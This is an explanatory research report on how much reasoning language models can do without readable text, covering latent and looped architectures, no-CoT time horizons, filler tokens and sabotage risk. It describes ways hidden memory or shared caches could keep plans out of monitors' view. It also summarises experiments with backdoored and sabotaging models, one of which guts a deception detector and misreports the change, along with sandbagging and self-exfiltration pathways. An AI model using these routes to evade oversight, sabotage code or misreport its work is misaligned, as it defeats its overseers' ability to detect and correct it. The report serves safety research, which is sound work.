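Depth has grown slowly under the traditional design. Redwood found no open model that reasons in text with an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass. If that relationship holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would double every three to four years. Developers have made models reason longer mainly by letting them write more.

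The measure can also overstate what a model could do in secret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. This adds about 200 steps per layer, or about 12,200 across its 61 layers. Redwood points out that this procedure has no learned parameters and could not carry out any dangerous reasoning, and it treats the high count as a flaw in how it defined the measure.

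### Designs that let reasoning continue unread

Other designs pass information forward without using readable tokens, which researchers call latent reasoning. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) divides it into two broad kinds. In vertical recurrence, the model runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, which makes each column of the grid taller. In horizontal recurrence, the model carries a hidden state along the sequence and updates it at each token.

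The well-known COCONUT method replaces the written chain of thought with a continuous one. The model takes the list of numbers at the top of one column and feeds it in at the bottom of the next, without choosing a token. After a set number of these steps, it returns to text and gives its answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a written token carries about 15 bits of information, while a list of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 40,960, though a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that one such list can hold several lines of reasoning at once, so the model can explore them in parallel before settling on an answer.

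| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing that can return to a lower layer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Layers repeated k times per token | The state between repetitions | Up to k times that of one pass |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | A hidden state that moves from token to token | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous chain of thought with C steps | The full state at the top of the network | O(CL(log T + log D)) |
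| Unreadable memory that lasts between calls | Whatever earlier calls stored | None in terms of L, T and D |

In the third row, the length of the text enters as T instead of log T. A network with 26 recurrent layers that reads 32,768 tokens could therefore have a hidden chain of almost 32,800 layer-sized steps, because information can move forward 32,768 times as well as up 26 times. However, this bound can be much too high for some designs. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent form that works in parallel, so Redwood gives it only a moderately higher depth than a transformer. It helps here to measure the function rather than the program, because a network that runs one token at a time may not have to.

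The fourth row grows even faster. With 1,000 continuous steps, the depth is about 1,000 times that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for this calculation that nobody can read the continuous steps, but leave open whether this is always true. If the lists of numbers stayed close to those that represent ordinary words, people might still be able to translate them.

Text diffusion models start with a rough or masked draft and revise many tokens at once. The depth of their unwritten reasoning depends on what they pass from one revision to the next. If a model passes only tokens, the depth is limited to that of a single revision. Some of these models also pass along unreadable numbers, and then the depth grows with every revision. Readers may learn little even from a readable draft. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model answers a question with 8 in one draft and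 7 in the next. A reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why.

### Agents that store vectors

Unreadable memory matters most for the argument that a modular agent's plans have to pass through its logs. Memory stored as text does not raise an agent's opaque serial depth. Redwood applies this even to agents that summarize their own context, keep notes across sessions or send each other written messages. The run can involve millions of forward passes, but its NLS depth is still that of a single pass.

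Suppose the billing agent stored lists of internal numbers instead. In each session, the model would read back its saved state, continue working on a problem, and save its new state. After 1,000 sessions the hidden chain could be 1,000 passes long, and it would keep growing with each further session. One could still calculate an upper limit on its length by counting all the calls to the model or all the writes to memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that limit to be too high to reassure anyone.

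The interface log would still look complete. It would show when each write happened, which session made it and which numbers the scaffold stored, but no reviewer could tell a stored plan from a stored fact about the codebase. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a model could not hide a long-term plan in its agent's memory, but they assume that agents keep their plans as ordinary text, which would no longer be true. The model could form part of a plan in each session, so no single call would need to be capable of forming the whole plan.

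This does not apply to every agent whose developers call its memory a "vector database", because the form in which the information reaches the model is what matters. Many such databases use vectors only to find relevant notes, then put the text of those notes into the prompt. The encrypted reasoning that Anthropic returns to its customers adds nothing to the opaque serial depth, because it contains text that Anthropic can decrypt, even though the customer cannot read it.

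Redwood considers unreadable memory somewhat less worrying than a continuous chain of thought, because its loop runs much more slowly. It is more concerned about groups of agents that exchange internal states directly. NLS depth would measure the longest chain through such a group, but not the amount of computation the agents do in parallel, so Redwood suggests also tracking the total computation done without any readable text in between.

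### Looped layers and the Astra dispute

The topic reached the news in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by The Information that OpenAI built its new model Astra with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Later coverage focused on recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times for each token.

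*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, trying to calm the discussion. He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka, who writes about how language models work, similarly argued that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, but so does building a larger model, and neither stops a model from writing its reasoning down.

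A factor of two may still be significant. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the historical rate, even a doubling would have taken three to four years. Redwood also notes that Astra's chain of thought is much less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models, but Redwood cannot tell whether greater depth is the cause.

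A limit on the number of loops also might not limit hidden reasoning if loops share space in the cache. A looped model normally caches separate numbers for every loop, which takes a lot of memory, so engineers can let several loops share a slot. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored. When the next token's first loop reads that slot, it gets numbers from the previous token's sixth loop.

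Information has now moved down the grid without passing through a written token. The new token can build on it for another five loops and leave the result in the same slot for the next token. Over 100 tokens, the hidden chain could be around 500 loops long, even though no token had more than ten. The model would still have to produce tokens to keep the chain going, but they could be meaningless filler. In the experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, filler dots did not help, because an ordinary transformer has no path like this for carrying information forward.

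This shows only that the path exists. A model would still have to learn to use it, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. But Pachocki did not specify whether the depth he gave applies to one token or to a whole response. The distinction makes no difference in an ordinary transformer but could make a very large one with a shared cache, so an outsider would need to know the cache's layout as well as the number of loops.

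### What the bound leaves open

For an ordinary transformer, opaque serial depth limits some of the worst possibilities. Planning is the clearest example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a standard formal version of planning, in which an agent has to choose a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general, which suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one pass. Redwood lists dangerous tasks that seem to need a lot of sequential reasoning, such as starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company or working out how to disempower humanity. These tasks would require developing a strategy, finding its weaknesses and revising it. Redwood accepts that models could do some bad things without such reasoning.

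The limit also applies only to sequential steps, and a transformer can do a great deal in parallel. In one pass it can compare every line of a file with every other line, match all of them against patterns from its training, and weigh many possible continuations. Recognizing that a file handles payments, or that a certain check protects something valuable, probably involves much more parallel work than step-by-step deduction.

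Training can also change how much reasoning fits into the same number of layers. Redwood discusses a method that teaches a model to do several steps of its former chain of thought within a single pass. The model's depth stays the same, but it writes down less of its reasoning. Two models with equal opaque serial depth can therefore differ widely in what they can do without writing, and only performance tests can show by how much.

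A learned habit needs even less reasoning. Suppose training had left a model with a tendency to weaken a certain kind of check whenever it edits payment code. During the edit, the model would only have to recognize the situation and respond as it was trained to, much as it completes a familiar phrase. It would not have to think of a goal, compare strategies or consider how to avoid detection. An attacker who poisoned the training data, or another model in its written reasoning, could have done any long reasoning behind the habit much earlier. Redwood raises a version of this possibility when it warns that a shallow model might learn from a deeper model skills that it could not have developed alone.

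A habit of this sort may not be sabotage if it is a simple reflex, because the model doesn't conceive of any harm when it acts. That affects what investigators should conclude about the model's motives, but it makes little difference to the company that runs the altered code. Many cases also fall between reflex and deliberate planning, where the model recognizes an opportunity and adapts a familiar kind of flaw to an unfamiliar file. The bound allows these too if the adaptation takes few enough steps.

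### A code edit is also written text

A model can build on the part of an edit it has already written, so the edit can serve partly as a chain of thought. Redwood explicitly counts code as readable output. If Gemma 3 1B wrote a 200-token edit, its longest chain of operations without readable output would still be at most 4,490, but the chain across the whole edit could be up to 200 times as long, or 898,000 operations.

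The theorem of Li and colleagues requires only that the intermediate tokens carry results the model can use later. They don't have to be in English or look like reasoning, and code naturally carries such results. When the billing agent writes a line that calculates the last day of the month and gives the result a name, it no longer has to hold that calculation in its layers. It can refer to the name in the next line and use the new pass for something else.

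Code gives a model less room to write out its reasoning than free text does, because the tokens must also form a working edit. A model cannot try three approaches and reject two without leaving the rejected ones in the file. If it had to reason at length about whom to harm or when the harm would go unnoticed, it would have little room to do so in the lines of a date fix, unless it wrote its thoughts in a comment that everyone could see.

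But the model may not have to reason about any of that. Once the edit contains a harmful choice, the model can generate the later tokens from the code already there, much as it would in a harmless edit. The hidden reasoning could be as little as the computation behind the first token that departs from the change requested in the ticket.

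## How hard are the problems that models now solve without written reasoning?

Opaque serial depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row without writing, but it doesn't measure how much the model achieves in those steps. Researchers test that by giving models problems, preventing them from writing any reasoning, and counting how many they solve. In the broadest such study, which covers models up to April 2026, the best model solved about half of the problems that take a person three minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can probably solve about half of those that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although the test was too easy to measure it well.

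### How to read a time horizon

These figures are no-CoT time horizons, meaning the time a person needs for tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. The model itself may answer almost at once.

Test results are too noisy for researchers to simply look for the task length at which a model scores 50%. They fit a curve to all the results, usually a logistic one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

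Here p is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes, b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Task length doubles four times between one minute and 16, so each doubling halves the odds. The odds are even after two doublings, so the horizon is four minutes.

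On the same curve, the model has a 90% chance of completing a 27-second task and a 6% chance of completing an hour-long one. So a model with a four-minute horizon can be unreliable on four-minute tasks and still complete some much longer ones.

### Fourteen models on 43 benchmarks

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors, is a broad study that extends earlier research by Greenblatt, one of the co-authors. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Some questions need a single-token answer, while others need longer text or several turns. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote prompts and restricted the output format so that the model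 could not reason in text before it answered.

The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model. Some benchmarks included these times, and the researchers ran small trials to measure them for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate how long a person would need.

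The other measure was how much reasoning o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, had to write. It tried each question eight times, and the researchers used the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. They dropped any question that o3-mini never solved. This could have removed the hardest questions that newer models can solve without written reasoning, but Ward and colleagues say such cases were rare.

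| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Trend in 2028 | Trend in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | About 7 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Reasoning tokens of o3-mini | About 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | About 3,700 | About 12,000 |

The researchers calculated the intervals by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a different random selection of benchmarks, questions and model runs. The interval for human time is wide, partly because it also allows for errors in the times. But even its slow end implies a horizon of almost 10 minutes by 2030.

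The trend changed little when the researchers left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times. It also held when they added tasks with longer outputs and several turns. Those tasks are closer to what a coding agent does, because the model can build on text it has already written. Across subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

Models that write out their reasoning have improved faster. An earlier METR study found that their time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. The trends with and without written reasoning were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged, because most of the later progress came from reasoning in text. This was good for overseers, who could read the reasoning behind the abilities that grew fastest.

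### What a minute of human time measures

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a neural network. Multiplying two long numbers counts as a task of a few seconds because people in the study could use a calculator, but a model has to do the whole multiplication in its layers. Human times overstate the difficulty of searches, because a person might need ten minutes to find one odd line in a long file, while a transformer can compare all the lines at once. A horizon of three minutes therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three minutes of step-by-step deduction.

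The token measure doesn't use Claude's estimates of human time, yet it shows growth at a similar rate, so those estimates are less likely to have created the trend. However, the measure doesn't fully separate deduction from search, because o3-mini may also write out a search line by line.

Recall can make a model look better at reasoning than it is. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025, a maths competition, the model scored highly without writing any reasoning, even though most of the problems take experienced people at least 10 minutes. Anthropic attributes this to leaked problems rather than strong hidden reasoning. On a set of unleaked maths problems that Greenblatt compiled, the model's horizon was only about 2.4 minutes, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did equally well.

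Ward and colleagues keep their questions private to avoid such leaks. Some of the questions still test factual recall, so they describe their main figure as a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. The 2.4-minute figure for Greenblatt's problems suggests that recall did not inflate theirs enormously, though the models and tasks differ.

Ward and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound on what models can do without readable reasoning. Models trained to reason at length may underperform when they have to answer immediately. A model might also learn to encode its reasoning in harmless-looking text, which these tests would not measure. However, the tests measure only what models can do when they are prevented from writing out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues don't claim that models hide their reasoning in practice, and they note that some write it out even when they don't need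 to.

### Why repeating the problem helps

Anthropic also tested both Claude models with five repeats of each problem in the prompt, which raised their horizon from 2.4 to 3.3 minutes. At the rate of progress that Ward and colleagues found, an increase of this size would take about half a year.

Repeating the question probably helps because each token's column can use only what came before it. In the question "What is 4,817 times 2,936?", the columns for the first number can't use the second number. In a second copy of the question, every column can use the whole problem, so the model can start useful work much earlier. Each copy also gives the model more columns to work in.

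Even unrelated text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, can help a model solve a problem. Researchers call this text filler, and it gives the model more token positions to compute in. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 independent single-digit products, so a model with more positions could compute more of them in parallel and then combine them. Filler should help less with (8 + 5) × (17 − 9) − 6, because the model can work out both brackets at once but must then multiply the results before it can subtract 6.

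Filler adds columns but no layers, so it does little for work that must happen in sequence. Anthropic concludes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model benefits from filler to a limited extent, and that the extra computation must be "almost strictly parallel". The model's maths horizon is much higher when it can write its reasoning, although Anthropic redacted the figures.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and maths tests. The paper warned that this might not hold for larger models. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Greenblatt has since found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 do better with filler, although nobody had trained them to use it.

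### Thirteen models and the numbers from 1 to 100

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, studied the effect in more detail. They use the term "invisible reasoning" for computation that affects the answer but leaves no trace in the output that a person could interpret. They look for three signs of it:

- Filler makes the model more accurate.
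- The size of the effect depends on which filler they use.
- Different models do better with different filler.

Their main comparison tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on solving nested arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Each model saw ten solved examples before it answered. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not reason first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

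| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
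| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

(For models with an asterisk, the researchers could not write the beginning of the reply.)

With 1,000 problems per task, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but Opus 4.5's gains are much larger. None of the seven open models clearly improved on arithmetic, but several did on multiplication. This fits the idea that filler mainly helps with work a model can do in parallel, though most of the open models were so bad at the arithmetic that filler may not have been able to help.

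The 30-point gain of Opus 4.6 is probably misleading. When the researchers asked the model to write the filler itself, it also wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies, so the remaining problems may have been the easy ones. Discarding replies in this way can inflate a score. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on arithmetic when the researchers let it write out its reasoning and discarded the replies in which it did, but less than 60% when they prevented it from reasoning.

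Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.5 uses the filler to work on the problem. In a test with the word "pause" as filler, accuracy on multiplication rose by 8.9 points when the filler came after the question but only by 1.6 points when it came before, where the model had not yet processed the problem. Accuracy rose slightly more, by 10.2 points, when the model wrote the filler itself.

But Baherwani and colleagues also found an improvement that hidden work on the problem can't explain. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and ordinary filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler columns from receiving anything that came before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler may simply have changed the position of the answer or how the model distributed its attention. Outsiders can't run this test on Opus 4.5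 because its weights, unlike Qwen3-235B's, are not public.

The second and third signs are weaker evidence of reasoning than the first, because filler can have a strong effect that differs between models just because it disrupts how some of them answer. When the filler was a list of animals, Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero, and the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

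The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the model better at multiplication, but the trained model did equally well without filler. Training it to imitate filler text from Opus 4.5 didn't work either. This is only one model, but the results suggest that rewarding correct answers alone won't necessarily teach a model to use filler.

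### Following a second instruction silently

One of their experiments comes closer to what worries overseers, because Opus 4.5 had to check a property of an answer it had not written. The researchers told it to multiply two numbers, but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. It correctly answered "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. On two harder conditions, involving remainders after division by 3 and by 7, it succeeded at most 10% of the time, and filler made no significant difference.

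Baherwani and colleagues show that extra hidden computation can serve a second goal as well as the main task. But a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so a model had to check just two digits to detect one. Even with filler, one model missed more than half of the odd products. Qwen3-235B caught 98.8% of them with filler, but its accuracy on the remaining multiplications dropped from 69.4% to 52.1%. In both cases, the second goal was in the prompt, where an interface log would record it. The researchers say they demonstrated a capability and did not test whether it could get past a monitor in a realistic case.

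### Combining several remembered facts

Models have been surprisingly bad at some problems that a person would find short. For example, to give the population of the town where a certain novel's author was born, a model has to recall the author, then the birthplace, then the population. It may know all three facts and still fail, because it can't look up the birthplace until its layers have produced the author. If the layers that store birthplaces come before that point, it can't go back to them.

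*Reading Between the Dots* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions that combine three facts, and 34% when 300 counting tokens were added as filler. It is not obvious why filler helps so much when each fact depends on the one before. Perhaps the model finds the first fact in lower layers at some of the filler positions, which would leave more layers for the others.

A model's time horizon is an average over many kinds of tasks, so it can be a poor predictor of performance on any one of them. A model with a horizon of several minutes may still struggle with such a question, even though a person who knew the facts could answer it in seconds.

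### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at combining facts without written reasoning. Subramani compared the two in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, using questions that require several facts. On a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra was good at some, mediocre at others and bad at the rest. Subramani chose these problems to illustrate Astra's limits, so the results don't show its typical success rate.

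*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on the test set that Ward and colleagues had used. It estimates a horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had estimated 30 minutes on maths alone. The earlier trend had suggested about seven minutes by 2028, so even the low end of the range is well ahead of the trend. At a doubling time of 373 days, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken about two and a half years, and reaching 40 almost four.

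We can't tell from one model whether the trend has become steeper or Astra is an exception. Astra's biggest improvements were on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups and solving ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. One would expect this pattern from looped layers, but better training might have had a similar effect. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka still describes the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

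The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set, so a few more correct answers on the hardest tasks can change the result greatly. For example, if a model solves 90% of one-minute tasks and 75% of four-minute tasks, and the test contains nothing longer, the fitted curve puts its horizon at 16 minutes. If the model solves 80% of the four-minute tasks instead, the horizon becomes 43 minutes, and at 85% it becomes 12 hours.

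To get a usable estimate, the researchers assumed that Astra would fail on very long tasks that the test set doesn't include. A commenter on the post objected that this assumption affects the result and asked what evidence supported it. One of the researchers replied that the curve isn't informative for a model that solves almost everything, and that Astra still does badly on some fairly short puzzles, such as Sudoku and KenKen. This reply seems reasonable, because solving these puzzles often means trying a number, following its consequences and taking it back, which is hard to do without writing. Astra's poor results on them support the view that it has a limit, but are weak evidence for whether that limit is closer to 15 minutes or an hour.

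OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, but that the risk may be largely confined to "lower reasoning tasks". If Astra can do tasks that take a human half an hour without writing any reasoning, that category may be fairly large.

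## Does a harmful code edit need more reasoning than one call can hide?

An edit that merely does some harm probably doesn't need more reasoning than one call can hide. The model is already changing the file, it knows many kinds of flawed code, and training could have given it a tendency to write them. An edit that has to advance a larger plan takes more reasoning, because the model must work out which flaw would help, where to put it and who could use it later. Much of Anthropic's case that Claude poses little risk of sabotage depends on how hard this would be.

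### The parts of a sabotage task

Suppose the billing agent corrects the due dates and, in the same edit, weakens a check on who may change an invoice. The model must have a motive, recognize the file as an opportunity, and write a harmful change that keeps the program working. In more ambitious cases, the change must also serve a goal beyond the edit.

| Part of the task | What a habit from training could supply | What would take planning in the particular case |
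|---|---|---|
| Having a motive | A tendency to do harm in certain situations | Deriving a reason for harm from what the model has just read |
| Seeing an opportunity | Recognition of a familiar kind of file or request | Judging who will review the change, and how closely |
| Making a harmful change | A familiar kind of flaw | Finding a flaw that fits an unusual program |
| Keeping the program working | Ordinary programming skill | Tracing effects through many other files |
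| Serving a goal beyond the edit | Very little, unless training covered the same situation | Working out who could use the flaw, when, and for what |

A model can act on a motive without thinking about it during the call, as the earlier example of a learned habit showed. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes two forms a bad motive could take. A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them across very different situations and try to hide them from people. Context-dependent misalignment would be enough to cause one bad edit, even though a model with it would take on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations and would neither pursue nor hide that goal elsewhere.

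A transformer can easily recognize payment code. Judging whether anyone will look closely at the change is harder, since the prompt may contain nothing about that. A model that sabotaged code by habit would skip this judgement, but it would also sabotage files that reviewers read carefully.

Writing the flaw and keeping the program working are both close to ordinary programming. Models write flawed code by accident, and they keep the rest of a program working when they make honest edits. Doing both on purpose may take some extra computation. In the multiplication experiments described earlier, a second instruction made one model noticeably worse at its main task.

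The last part is the hardest to supply in advance. A weakened check harms the billing company whether or not anyone planned to use it. But if the flaw is meant to help somebody, that person or system has to find it, reach it and gain something they could not easily have got otherwise. All of this depends on facts outside the file, many of which did not exist when the model was trained.

### Insecure code as a habit

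Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training can make a model routinely write harmful code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of similar requests it had not seen, while the original model almost never did. The fine-tuned model wrote no chain of thought, so a reviewer would have had only the code to examine.

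The study became well known for the model's behavior outside programming. On eight selected open questions, about topics such as its wishes or its views on humans and AI, about 20% of the model's answers were clearly misaligned, such as suggestions that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned, along with the coding pattern, something about what kind of assistant would give people flawed code without telling them.

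In another version, the training examples contained flaws only if a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the open-ended questions when the marker was present and to almost none when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have seen a normal model. A model can therefore learn to recognize when to misbehave as part of the habit itself.

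These were short, self-contained programming tasks with no reviewer to get past, and the flaws weren't part of a plan. Later replications mostly tested whether misalignment spread to other topics, not whether the models kept writing flawed code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

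Anthropic does not expect this kind of training data to cause acute harm if someone slipped it into a future Claude model's training. It argues that ordinary training on any significant quantity of clean data would probably outweigh the effect. Betley and colleagues' main experiment doesn't settle this, because they added the flawed code at the end of training, with no other data mixed in.

### Three models that Anthropic trained to sabotage it

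Anthropic has also trained models to sabotage its work, to test whether its pre-release checks would catch them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it reason about this in a scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the reasoning and trained three models on the remaining text, in which ordinary work sessions ended in a harmful response.

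All three models learned to sometimes commit flagrant sabotage when they worked on Anthropic's code. Two harmless models used for comparison never did. The planning took place once, before training, and the new models did not have to repeat it.

Such a model may need little strategy. In one test conversation, a user asked it to repair a program that checked the outputs of other AI models and kept running out of memory. The model removed the patterns that the program used to detect deception and other misconduct, then told the user that it had fixed the problem and simplified the detector. It did not have to search for a valuable target because the user had given it one.

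The sabotage carried over to some new situations but not all. Two of the three models had no sabotaged answers to questions in their training, yet they also gave worse answers to questions about Anthropic's work. The sabotage spread less to coding sessions by outside users of the same tool, where the two models trained on subtler examples committed flagrant sabotage in less than 1% of their responses. On most other tasks, the three models did about as well as the harmless ones.

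The motive also reappeared, even though the researchers had deleted it from the examples. When they gave one model the opening words of a sentence about its next deployment, it completed the sentence with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues think this may be a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a model with such a habit may sometimes reveal its motive.

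Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. An automated agent had prepared about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged many of the incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence did not show up in its averages or summary report.

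The researchers had not trained the models to conceal anything, which they name as the main limitation. They also had another model check for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, and it found some in the harmless models' work too. A small flaw in one edit would be much harder to interpret than the cases that exposed the sabotaging models.

### Frequency and complexity

These experiments suggest that training can supply most of what a simple harmful edit needs. Anthropic's risk reports are mainly about sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a much higher bar. The Opus 4.6 report describes eight ways this could happen and rates each by frequency, meaning how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, meaning how difficult its hardest single action would be.

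| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Protection from monitoring and similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
| Code backdoors that help future models | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside servers and operating there | Low | High | Moderate |
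| Running inside Anthropic without permission for a long time | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic rates code backdoors as highly complex because a valuable one would have to meet several conditions. It would have to add a lot to the weaknesses the systems already had, and future models would have to find it much more easily than Anthropic's staff could. Those models also couldn't be far more capable than people, since they would then gain little from the backdoor. Anthropic concludes that creating such a backdoor would probably take significant strategic thinking, many attempts, or both. Reliably avoiding raising alarms would also take a lot of skill.

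Many attempts could partly make up for a lack of planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful planning produces a useful backdoor half the time, while a flaw from a blind habit is useful once in 200 times. The habit would need 139 attempts to have a 50% chance of producing at least one useful flaw. A widely used coding agent could easily make that many edits, though each flaw would give reviewers another chance to notice the pattern.

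The high rating applies to the backdoor's value, not to the work of writing it. A flaw that lets a stranger change the billing company's invoices could be simple to write and expensive for the company, but it would not help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's table therefore does not show that harmful code edits in general are too hard for a model to make in one call.

Diffuse underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the reverse case. A model might deliberately write buggy code, spend too long on an experiment or give a wrong explanation for a fault. Each act can be very simple, but it is hard to do this often enough to matter without making noticeably more mistakes than people expect from the model. Because people still take part in most of the work, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging by Opus 4.6 would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time it takes to run an experiment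 or build a safeguard.

Sabotage is easier to prevent when it requires frequent or complex actions. If a model has to misbehave often and in many separate situations, tests should reveal a consistent tendency. If the actions are complex, the model is more likely to make an obvious error or write down its plan. Anthropic accepts that the less these conditions apply, the more it has to rely on monitoring and other safeguards specific to each pathway.

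None of the eight pathways has both low frequency and low complexity, presumably because a single easy action would rarely cause a catastrophe. But a harmful edit to the billing program could be a single easy action. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its evidence gave strong reassurance about sabotage that takes a long series of reliable steps, but less about one-off actions.

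### When the model has nothing to think over

Anthropic expects monitoring to provide only weak protection against sandbagging. A model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention its intentions often enough for someone to notice. But sometimes the context makes both the reason to sandbag and the best way to do it obvious. The model may then write no reasoning about it, which would "give us nothing to detect in our monitoring". Anthropic adds that a model may behave differently in these simple cases than in complex ones, so good results on the complex cases don't rule out occasional sandbagging.

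The same reasoning seems to apply to a simple harmful edit. Suppose a model tends to weaken safety checks and receives a request to speed up a slow one. The request identifies the check and provides a plausible reason to change it, so written reasoning would help the model very little.

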